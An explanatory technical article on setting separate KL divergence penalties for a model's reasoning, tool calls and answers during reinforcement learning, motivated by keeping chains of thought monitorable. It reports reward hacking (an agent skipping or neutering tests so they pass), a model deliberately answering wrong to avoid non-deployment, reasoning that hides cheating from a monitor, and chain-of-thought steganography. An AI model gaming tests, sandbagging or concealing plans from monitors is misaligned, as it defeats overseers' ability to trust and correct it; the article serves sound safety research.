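# Different divergence penalties for a model's reasoning, tool calls and answers

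## Divergence penalties and readable reasoning

A divergence penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that penalizes the model for behaving differently from an earlier version of itself. Developers add it during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the better-scored responses more likely. Without a constraint like this, the model can learn to produce useless text that scores highly.

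Usually a single penalty covers everything the model writes. But current models write several kinds of text in one response: reasoning (also called a chain of thought) before acting or answering, calls to tools such as a code editor, and an answer for the user. Each such stretch of text is a segment, and a developer can set a higher penalty on one segment than on another. Interest in doing this comes mostly from safety research. People and automated monitors read the reasoning to check whether a model is cheating, and training can make the reasoning hard to read, or readable but misleading. A stronger penalty on the reasoning might prevent these changes. Researchers disagree about whether it would, what the drawbacks would be, and whether the penalty belongs on a different segment.

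### How reinforcement learning changes the text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw picks the next one. Reinforcement learning alters those probabilities. One common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which the Chinese company DeepSeek went on to use for the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A round of it goes like this:

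1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, 16 of them in *DeepSeek-R1*.
2. A grader scores each response. For a mathematics problem this can be a short program that compares the final answer with the correct one and returns 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
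4. An update to the model raises the probability of every token in the responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can do.

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the model's update.

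In step 4 of this basic form of GRPO, all tokens in a response share one advantage, so the update affects the thousands of reasoning tokens before the answer even if the grader checks only the last line. DeepSeek's researchers deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. For their first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they rewarded only correct answers and the use of separate tags for reasoning and answer. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read in places and mixed English with Chinese.

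### The reference model and the KL penalty

The usual brake compares the model in training with a reference model, a frozen copy that normally dates from just before this stage of training. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the whole response, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, taken over text that the trained model writes. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the penalty works token by token: each token contributes $\beta$ times the difference between its log-probability under the trained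 model and under the reference model.

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose that at some point the reference model writes "wait" half the time and "so" half the time, and that after training the model writes "wait" 90% of the time. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats.}$$

The divergence between two identical models is zero. Divergence adds up over the tokens in a response, so a thousand tokens with a divergence of 0.368 nats each would total 368 nats.

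How far the model moves depends on $\beta$. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results to sum to one. If "wait" earns a reward of 1 and "so" earns 0, a $\beta$ of 0.455 gives the 90/10 split above. Doubling $\beta$ gives 75/25, and halving it gives 98.8/1.2.

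The penalty is much larger when the trained model writes something the reference model would hardly ever write than when it stops writing something the reference model would write. Always producing a token that had a 1% chance under the reference model gives a penalty of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. Never producing a token that had a 50% chance gives a penalty of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

Implementations differ in their formulas and even more in their settings. Older algorithms subtract the penalty from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* moved it into the training loss and estimated it with a formula that never goes negative on a single token. In the two-token example, that formula gives 0.14 for each "wait" and 2.39 for each "so", which averages to the same 0.368. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001. In the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, the researchers also replaced the reference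 model with the current model every 400 steps, over a total of 10,400 steps. A penalty against a moving reference limits how fast the model drifts but puts no firm limit on how far it ends up from where it began.

### Why developers added it

The divergence penalty is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a network that had learned to write melodies from data and tuned it with rules from music theory to improve it. They did not fully trust the rules as a measure of good music, so they penalized divergence from a fixed copy of the original network. The tuned network followed the rules while keeping most of what it had learned from real melodies.

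Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model. Their reward came from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of several texts a person would prefer. They used the penalty to keep the output varied, to keep the text within the range where the reward model's predictions were reliable, and to keep the text coherent and on topic, which their human raters were not judging. They also found that runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence in nats and used a controller to adjust $\beta$ to reach it, in effect giving each run a divergence budget.

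In that project, a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. With both flipped, the model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text, which the raters had instructions to mark lowest. Closeness to a reference model kept the English fluent but did not keep the content in line with what the project intended.

Researchers have studied the second of those three purposes most. A reward is nearly always a proxy for what the designers want, and a model can raise its proxy reward while getting worse at what they want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the regime where a higher proxy reward means a strictly lower true reward. It also describes the standard experiment, in which a fixed "gold" reward model replaced human judges. As divergence from the starting model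 grew, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then fell.

Reward hacking is the behavioural side of the same problem, in which the model earns the reward in a way its designers did not intend. It can happen without a learned reward model. For example, if the reward for a coding task depends on all the tests passing, a model can earn it by disabling the tests. Programs that check answers are still harder to fool than reward models, which is one reason many recent recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty, as Lambert reports in *Lecture 10*.

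### The parts of a transcript

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) includes excerpts from the output of an agent, a model that works through a task with tools. The agent had a partly finished code repository and was told to make all the tests pass. The table divides one run into its parts. The reasoning and the tool call come from OpenAI's excerpt, and the tool result and the answer are invented to complete the pattern.

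| Part | Who writes it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The model | A plan to add a function to the test configuration that always skips; "This should skip all tests." |
| Tool call | The model | A code patch that adds the function |
| Tool result | The software environment | A report that every test was skipped and none failed |
| Answer | The model | A message telling the user that the test suite no longer fails |

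The tool call and the answer are outputs because they have effects outside the model's own text. The reasoning has such effects only through them. The model does not write the tool result, so training has no probability to raise and no divergence to penalize there, though the result influences everything the model writes next. In a long run, reasoning, tool calls and results alternate many times before any answer appears. In formulas, $z$ denotes the reasoning and $o$ the outputs, and each segment the model writes has its own penalty strength, or segment weight: $\beta_r$ for reasoning, $\beta_t$ for tool calls and $\beta_a$ for answers.

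### Why overseers read the reasoning

Anyone who looks at that patch can see what is wrong with it, but problems in ten thousand lines of new code are much harder to spot, so a plain statement of the plan helps a great deal. OpenAI used an older model, GPT-4o, to monitor a stronger one during training, and GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave some monitors only the reasoning, and these still clearly beat monitors that had only the tool calls and answers. Readable reasoning can also help with the other parts of oversight, which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues list in *Loss of Oversight* as auditing a model before release and investigating incidents afterwards.

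*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, gives the fullest account of why this works and why it might stop working. It offers two reasons to expect useful information in the reasoning text. The first is necessity. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves upward through the layers while the model computes a token, and the model can bring a late result back to the early layers only by writing it down as a token. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out their plans even when the task does not force them to. Ordinarily, no grader scores the reasoning directly, so it can also contain things that training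 has taught the model to keep out of its answers.

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because it may not last. Training that rewards only outcomes does nothing to keep the reasoning in ordinary English. Developers may start grading the reasoning, which could teach models to write what graders like. Training aimed only at the answers can also change the reasoning, an effect known as spillover, because the same weights produce both. New architectures might let models do long computations without writing anything. The paper also notes that the method already has limits, since some harmful acts need little reasoning, and a clean-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without one.

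### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

"Readable" covers three properties that can come apart.

Legibility is whether a reader can understand the reasoning text, so confused or mistaken reasoning can still be fully legible. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility from 0 to 4. They separately score coverage, their term for whether the text contains all the steps someone would need to reach the same output.

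Faithfulness is whether the text matches what the model goes on to do and why. The reasons are the harder part to check, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare the text with it directly.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what it can read. It depends on the monitor as much as on the text. Guan and colleagues score it by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheats and clears 95% of honest runs scores 0.76, and one that guesses by coin flip scores 0.25.

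Garbled text can still reveal a plan. Emmons and colleagues rewrote good reasoning in simple codes and in a fictional language. Legibility scores fell sharply, but by their definitions such text can keep a perfect coverage score if decoding it recovers every step. Whether it is monitorable then depends on the reader. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful output in French, which is useless to a monitor that doesn't know French.

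Fluent reasoning can hide a reward hack. In another excerpt from OpenAI, the agent was trained with a penalty whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning. Its reasoning considers why a counter rises when it should not and proposes a repair, with half a line at the end about adapting the test instead. The agent then replaces the test's check with a statement that does nothing. A better monitor does not help much with text like this. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studied models whose reasoning either looked compliant or shrank to short, uninformative phrases while their outputs gamed the reward. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised two versions of the monitorability score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average.

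Incomplete text can be enough for a monitor to work with. Guan and colleagues told a model that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge, then asked it a cybersecurity question. One response includes the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Even if only that line survived, it would show that the model chose the wrong answer deliberately, though not how it found the right answer or why it avoided it.

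A divergence penalty measures how improbable the new text is under the reference model. It doesn't measure any of these properties directly, and it tracks them unevenly. Coded or garbled reasoning gets a large penalty because the reference model would almost never write it, but leaving out a plan can get a small one. If the reference model announced its plan in half of the runs where it cheated, a model that never announces one adds about 0.69 nats at that choice.

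A small divergence can also change a model's outputs more than a large one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that a very small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. If 2,000 tokens of reasoning each shift by 0.01 nats, the total is 20 nats, but a reader might notice only a slight change of style. A single token in a tool call that turns a repair into a skipped test might add only 4.6 nats. If training limits total divergence, developers have to decide which segments should be allowed to diverge.

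## How one penalty is divided among segments

A divergence penalty on a whole response splits exactly into a part for the reasoning and a part for the outputs. A developer can weight the two parts differently and use a short calculation to find the behaviour that ideal training would produce.

### Splitting the divergence

A model writes its reasoning $z$ before its output $o$, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

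$$\pi(z,o \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(o \mid x,z)$$

The reference model's probability factors in the same way. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, and averaging the log-ratio over responses from the trained model gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{total}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(o \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

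Each segment's divergence can be divided in the same way, down to single tokens. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) write the divergence of a whole sequence as the expected sum of its token-level divergences.

The output term compares the trained and reference models after the same reasoning. If training changes how a model reasons, but the model still answers exactly as the reference model would after that new reasoning, the output divergence is zero, even if the final answers are completely different from those the reference model gives after its own reasoning. The term also averages over reasoning that the trained model writes, so once the model stops producing some kind of reasoning, what it would have output afterwards no longer counts.

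### The best policy under two weights

For simplicity, let a single weight $\beta_a$ cover all the outputs. The weighted objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta_r\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{reasoning}} - \beta_a\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{output}}$$

where $R$ is the reward and the two divergences are the terms of the chain rule. The solution builds on Lambert's formula for the best policy under a single penalty. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states it for any choice with a reward $f$ and a penalty strength $\beta$, and adds the highest achievable score, $\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\exp(f/\beta)]$. Any other policy falls short of that score by $\beta$ times its divergence from the best one. A response with two segments needs this result twice, starting from the end.

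1. Fix a piece of reasoning $z$. Only the output is left to choose, so the best output policy is
$$\pi^*(o \mid x,z) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x,z)\,\exp(R/\beta_a)$$
2. The highest score available after $z$, with the output penalty already subtracted, is the value of that reasoning:
$$V(z) = \beta_a \ln \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(R/\beta_a)\big]$$
3. Treat $V(z)$ as the reward for writing $z$. The best reasoning policy is
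$$\pi^*(z \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\,\exp(V(z)/\beta_r)$$

When the weights are equal, the steps give the usual formula. Step 1 divides by $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\exp(R/\beta)] = \exp(V(z)/\beta)$ to make the output probabilities sum to one. Step 3 multiplies by the same factor, which cancels the division and leaves $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,o \mid x)\exp(R/\beta)$, up to a constant.

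*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) contains a more general theorem. It models a decision as a tree in which every branching point can have its own penalty strength, and solves the tree backwards with the same two formulas. A separate weight $\beta_t$ for tool calls therefore only adds a step, and the calculation averages over tool results, which the model does not choose. Each token's target must use the value $V$, however. Zhang shows that if it uses ordinary expected reward instead, the token-level solutions do not generally multiply together into the best policy for the whole response.

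### What the output weight does to the reasoning

The output weight also affects the reasoning, because $V(z)$ depends on $\beta_a$. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the two extremes of this kind of value, and *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) gives them for language models. When the output penalty is very strong, $V(z)$ is the average reward the reference model would earn after that reasoning. When the output penalty is close to zero, $V(z)$ is the best reward of any output the reference model might produce after it. All reasoning that leaves a good output possible is then worth about the same, so the reward has almost no effect on the reasoning.

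A small example has numbers for both segments. A model answers a mathematics question after either careful or quick reasoning. The reference model reasons carefully 20% of the time and then answers correctly 90% of the time. After quick reasoning it is correct 30% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The formulas give these best policies:

| $\beta_r$ | $\beta_a$ | Careful reasoning | Correct answers | Reasoning divergence (nats) | Answer divergence (nats) |
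|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | | 20% | 42% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 37% | 84% | 0.074 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 21% | 81% | 0.001 | 0.366 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 45% | 60% | 0.155 | 0.003 |

Raising $\beta_r$ to 5 keeps the reasoning almost unchanged, and accuracy falls by only three points. The model still reasons quickly most of the time, but its answers after quick reasoning are now correct 76% of the time, up from 30%. Raising $\beta_a$ to 5 keeps the answers almost unchanged, and the reasoning changes more than it did under equal weights. With $\beta_a$ at 0.5, careful reasoning is worth 0.95 and quick reasoning 0.54, a gap of 0.42 before rounding. With $\beta_a$ at 5, the gap is 0.59 because the model can no longer make up for quick reasoning by improving the answer.

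When success is rare, the pressure on the reasoning is greatest at an intermediate output weight $\beta_a$, so a stronger output penalty does not always push harder on the reasoning. Suppose that one kind of reasoning leads the reference model to a correct answer once in 100 attempts and another kind once in 10,000. The gap in value between them is 0.23 when $\beta_a$ is 0.05, 0.42 when $\beta_a$ is 0.1, and 0.01 when the output cannot move at all.

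Unequal weights are also equivalent to a change in the reward. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* proves that any such tree has an equivalent with different penalty strengths and suitably altered rewards. Here, training with $\beta_r = 5$ and $\beta_a = 0.5$ has the same optimum as training with a uniform penalty of 0.5 and a reward of $R - 0.9\,V(z)$. The stronger penalty on reasoning thus cancels nine-tenths of the incentive to write more valuable reasoning, whether the reasoning is valuable because it works through the problem or because it finds a way to game the grader.

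These are optima, and a real training run may not reach them. The example assumes that a model can answer more accurately after quick reasoning just by shifting probability towards the correct answer. A model that needs the careful working to find the answer can't do that. The same parameters also produce both segments, so training can't set the two policies independently.

### Fixed weights and budgets

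A fixed weight sets the price of a nat of divergence and leaves the amount open. A divergence budget sets the amount and leaves the price open. With separate budgets $B_r$ and $B_a$, training maximizes the expected reward subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{reasoning}} \le B_r \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}_{\text{output}} \le B_a$$

The standard method for such problems gives each limit a multiplier, and the multipliers play the same role as $\beta_r$ and $\beta_a$. At the optimum, $\beta_r$ is the extra reward per nat that the model could earn from a slightly larger reasoning budget. If the model would stay within a limit anyway, that limit's multiplier is zero.

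A single budget for the whole response has only one multiplier, so it weights every segment equally. In the mathematics example, a total budget of 0.38 nats gives the equal-weights row of the table, with 0.07 nats on the reasoning and 0.31 on the answer. Any other division of the same total would earn less reward. A developer who wants a different division for the sake of oversight has to set a second limit or a second weight.

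In practice a controller can find the multipliers during training. After each batch it measures the divergence $D_r$ of the reasoning and updates the weight by

$$\beta_r \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \beta_r + \eta\,(D_r - B_r)\big)$$

with a small step size $\eta$, and it does the same for the outputs. Ziegler and colleagues used a controller of this general kind for the divergence of whole responses. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) derives a version with several multipliers at once, for agents with limits on spending and not on divergence. Each multiplier rises when too large a share of runs exceeds its budget, falls when the share is below the tolerated rate, and stops at zero. The update for one budget does not involve the other multipliers, so a single batch of data can update all of them in parallel.

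A fixed $\beta_r$ and a divergence budget respond differently to a change in the reward. In the mathematics example with $\beta_a$ at 0.5, a reasoning budget of 0.02 nats corresponds to a $\beta_r$ of about 0.91. If the reward for a correct answer doubles and $\beta_r$ stays at 0.91, the reasoning divergence rises to 0.033 nats. A controller would raise $\beta_r$ to about 1.15 to bring the divergence back to 0.02. A budget is therefore safer for someone who wants a specific amount of drift, but it can block useful changes as much as harmful ones.

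Some algorithms instead limit the divergence of each update. *LoGRA* (2026) predicts how much divergence a proposed update would cause and rescales the update to fit the limit. Predicted divergence grows with the square of the update's size, so an update that would cause four times the permitted divergence is halved. Rescaling changes only the size of the update, not its direction, so it can't protect one segment at the expense of another. Like a moving reference model, this method also doesn't limit the total drift.

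### Why a uniform penalty is already uneven

Most training uses one weight for everything. That does not treat the segments alike, because they differ so much in length. Take a response with 2,000 reasoning tokens that diverge by 0.01 nats each and 100 answer tokens that diverge by 0.05 nats each:

| Segment | Tokens | Nats per token | Total nats | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 2,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 80% |
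| Answer | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 20% |

The reasoning accounts for 80% of the divergence, although it drifts only a fifth as much per token as the answer. With a $\beta$ of 0.04 on the sum, the penalty would be 0.8 for the reasoning and 0.2 for the answer, which together equal the reward for a correct answer. The total is also a poor measure of the answer's drift. If that drift doubled to 0.1 nats per token, the total would rise only from 25 nats to 30.

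Averaging over tokens changes each segment's share of the penalty only if each segment is averaged separately. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic form of GRPO, which divides both the reward term and the penalty by the length of the response. In the example, the divergence becomes 25/2,100, or about 0.012 nats per token, and the reasoning still accounts for 80% of it. The balance between reward and penalty within the response also stays the same, though each token of a long response counts for less than a token of a short one. If a developer averaged only the penalty, it would become 2,100 times weaker in this example, and weaker still for longer responses.

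Averaging the divergence separately over each segment's tokens reverses the shares. The reasoning contributes 0.01 and the answer 0.05, so the answer accounts for 83% of the penalty. Each answer token has 20 times the weight of a reasoning token, whereas the plain sum weights them equally, even though both segments have the same $\beta$. If the developer subtracts these averages from the reward, the model can also reduce its penalty by lengthening its reasoning. Adding 2,000 reasoning tokens with no divergence would halve the reasoning average, although the original 2,000 tokens would be no closer to the reference model.

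*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related effect of length in models that attempt a problem, check the result, and either stop or try again. It divides the text into attempts, which include working and a candidate answer, and decisions to stop or retry. An attempt of $L$ tokens contributes $L$ terms to the divergence, while a decision contributes one. Attempts are typically 100 to 500 tokens long, so the immediate penalty on an attempt is about 100 to 500 times as large as the penalty on a decision. But the reward pushes on both equally, because every token shares the same advantage. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty holds back changes in how the model generates attempts and leaves its decisions relatively free to change.

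Their derivation assumes that the penalty is part of the reward, that a response is either right or wrong, that a decision takes one token, and that log-ratios are similar in size on every token. It leaves out the clipping of updates, although they argue that the difference in scale would remain with clipping. Retries complicate the analysis because each one leads to another long attempt. Under their equations, the full penalty for deciding to retry includes the expected divergence of that attempt, which can be far larger than the penalty on the decision token itself.

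The paper's experiments support the claim about length only indirectly, because they compare two training methods rather than stronger and weaker divergence penalties. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, then tested it on other sizes. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. The examples included checking and retrying. On three-digit by six-digit problems, accuracy was 90% with reinforcement learning and 49% with supervised fine-tuning. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, it was 34% and 0%. The model trained with reinforcement learning still rejected roughly 40% to 60% of its wrong attempts on the harder problems, whereas the other model almost stopped rejecting them. These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning mainly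 improves decisions, but the argument about the penalty rests on the derivation.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about final answers in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They study training without known correct answers, where the model is rewarded if its answer matches the most common one in its group of responses. Their lemma holds that a uniform token-by-token penalty favours concentrating the change on the answer. Each token that departs from the reference model adds a non-negative amount to the penalty, so a change spread over the reasoning is penalised at many positions. The reward depends only on agreement between the answers, so the model can obtain it by changing a few answer tokens.

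Ye and colleagues observed collapses of this kind. Accuracy rose early in training, then fell sharply as the number of different answers in a batch shrank, until the model gave the same answer to different questions. They stopped the collapse by excluding the answer tokens from the update.

The proof of the lemma is a short verbal argument without a bound, and it assumes that the model can get the reward without changing its reasoning. That is plausible when the answers only have to agree with each other, but it can fail when the reasoning helps the model find the answer. Suppose the reference model gives the desired answer 1% of the time after its usual reasoning. Always giving that answer would add 4.6 nats of divergence. Suppose the reference model also opens with a different first step 10% of the time, and this step leads to the desired answer in 90% of cases. Always taking that step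 adds 2.3 nats, and always giving the answer after it adds another 0.1. The total of 2.4 nats is about half the divergence from changing the answer directly.

Length alone doesn't determine where a model can change under a uniform penalty. A few large changes can incur a smaller penalty than many small ones, and changing a single well-placed reasoning token can incur a smaller penalty than either. A uniform penalty most clearly discourages diffuse changes, such as a new style throughout a long chain of thought.

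### How the code changes the effective weights

All of this assumes that training follows the exact gradient of the objective, the direction of parameter change that raises the objective fastest. Common training code does not always follow it, and the resulting errors can be larger for some segments than for others.

The code usually estimates the divergence from the tokens the model sampled. The k1 formula is the log-ratio for each token, and k3 is a formula from *DeepSeekMath* that is never negative. Both are correct on average, and the code can use either one in the reward or in the training loss, which it then differentiates.

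A correct estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a correct gradient. Changing the model alters both the log-ratio on each token and which tokens the model writes, but differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) also describes this problem. Tang and Munos show that with k1 in the loss, the expected gradient is zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. They also show that with k3 in the loss, the gradient at each token is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one. This still pulls the model back, but towards a different compromise between reward and closeness to the reference model.

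*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested the four combinations by training two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics:

| Formula | Place | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

The combination with the correct gradient also produced better models, both on the kind of task used in training and on others.

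The bias of k3 in the loss depends on how far a token's probability has moved from the reference model's, so it matters when setting segment weights. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the correct strength of the pull back towards the reference model, $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with the strength that k3 gives in the loss, $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. If training has raised a token's probability by 5%, the two are almost equal. If it has raised the probability a hundredfold, the correct strength is 4.6 and k3 gives 0.99. A segment that changes through a few large increases, as a short answer might, is therefore restrained much less than its weight suggests, while one that changes through many small shifts gets nearly the full restraint. For tokens that have become much less likely, k3 pulls too strongly, and it can produce very large corrections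 on the rare occasions when the model writes one of them.

Another error comes from ignoring how early tokens change the text that follows, and so the later divergence. The exact gradient accounts for each reasoning token's effect on the divergence of the output it leads to, but Yao and colleagues show that a token-by-token penalty in the loss does not. The output weight then has no direct effect on the reasoning, which is trained on the reward that follows it, without deducting the output penalty. In the mathematics example with both weights at 0.5, this omission would shrink the gap between careful and quick reasoning from 0.42 to 0.23, and the share of careful reasoning would settle at 28% instead of 37%.

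Putting the penalty in the reward avoids that omission, but it works poorly with GRPO's normalization. Yao and colleagues note that subtracting the penalty before the group's scores are standardized reduces the token-level information to one number per response, which every token then shares. It also lets the standard deviation rescale the penalty. If all 16 responses in a group are correct, their scores differ only because of the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales those differences to a standard deviation of 1 however small $\beta$ is, so the standardized scores depend only on the ratio of $\beta_r$ to $\beta_a$.

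Normalization also changes the strength of the reward when the penalty is separate. With right-or-wrong rewards, that strength is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the question. This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%, so the same $\beta$ is in effect about five times weaker on very hard and very easy questions than on questions the model gets right half the time.

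Yao and colleagues' own method computes the advantage from the reward alone, then subtracts from each token's advantage the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. In their main large-model experiments on mathematics, it raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct and caused less drift than the usual penalty in the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reduces the estimation error at each position by summing exactly over the most probable tokens and sampling only from the rest.

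A controller that measures each segment's divergence can compensate for some of these faults by raising a segment's weight until its divergence is back within budget. It can't compensate for using k1 in the loss, because there a larger weight only adds more noise.

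## The case for holding the reasoning and letting the answers move

A developer who wants the reasoning to stay readable can set $\beta_r$ high and $\beta_a$ low. The model then keeps writing reasoning that people can follow, and the reward mostly changes what comes after it. The plan depends on four claims: the reference model's reasoning is readable, outcome rewards do nothing to keep it readable, a penalty can keep it close to the reference without anyone grading it, and the outputs can improve enough even if the reasoning changes little.

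### The argument

Reference models learn to write mainly from human text, so their reasoning is usually ordinary prose. An outcome reward does nothing to preserve that, because it depends only on how often the final answer is right, and any reasoning that leads to the same answers earns the same reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, treat a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and prove that the last model can end up arbitrarily far from human language. Supervised fine-tuning on example reasoning does put a finite limit on this drift, because the examples come from a fixed distribution.

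The proof concerns what the reward permits, and real training may stay well short of it. As Lambert notes in *Lecture 10*, a model that learns from its own samples tends towards solutions with a small divergence even without a penalty. Training for correct answers can even increase monitorability, although *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) points out that such training does not directly optimize it. Developers can't count on these effects, whereas an anchor would limit how far the reasoning diverges. Sullivan and Koller also found that separate runs from the same model, on the same data, developed different language. Anchoring all the runs to one reference could help monitors by giving them a single language to read.

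A KL penalty also doesn't require a monitor to judge the reasoning, so it cannot teach a model which admissions a particular monitor flags. When OpenAI penalized reasoning that a monitor had flagged, the model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. There is some older evidence that KL penalties work on language. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) reports that a KL term limited drift in both the structure and the meaning of messages during training on a reward. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports less success with a related constraint, a bonus for text to which a language model assigns high probability. The bonus reduced drift somewhat but did not preserve meaning, and it led to overuse of common grammatical words. A KL penalty should avoid some of that overuse, because it also penalizes a model for writing only the most probable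 text.

But a divergence penalty can still favour some content over other content, even when no judge grades the reasoning. Suppose the reference model writes about disabling tests in one of every 1,000 pieces of reasoning, and training has led the model to disable them every time. Describing the plan every time adds $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, to the reasoning divergence, while leaving it out adds almost nothing. If the model can disable the tests without first writing about it, a strong penalty on the reasoning encourages it to leave the plan out.

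The claim that outputs can improve on their own has some support. Answers are short, so changing a few tokens adds only a few nats of divergence, and in the mathematics example a strong penalty on the reasoning barely reduced accuracy. But that example assumed that the model did not need careful working, and experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest otherwise. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 29.5% on nine benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and code. Ordinary training with known correct answers raised this to 43.9%. Their method, which leaves the answer tokens out of the update, reached 43.3% without known answers. The methods differ in other ways too, but the model gained nearly as much without direct training on the answer tokens. In mathematics the answer mostly copies the last line of the working, so there is little in it to improve. A long piece of code leaves more room for improvement,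 but changing it can add more divergence than changing a short answer.

### Who has proposed it

No published run appears to put a KL penalty on the reasoning alone while a reward trains the whole response. The plan is still theoretical, and it combines ideas that people have proposed for other purposes.

The closest early discussion is a 2022 forum post, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*. It describes a training loop that keeps successful chains of thought, trains on them, and penalizes reasoning that diverges from the pretrained model. The post predicts a failure in which the model hides information in its choice between phrasings with the same meaning, such as "I'm hungry" and "I could use a snack". A commenter objected that the penalty applies to those choices too, and suggested weighting it more heavily on punctuation, common function words and choices between synonyms. The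 original poster accepted that any change adds divergence, but expected training to hide information wherever the pretrained model is least certain, because changes there add the least divergence.

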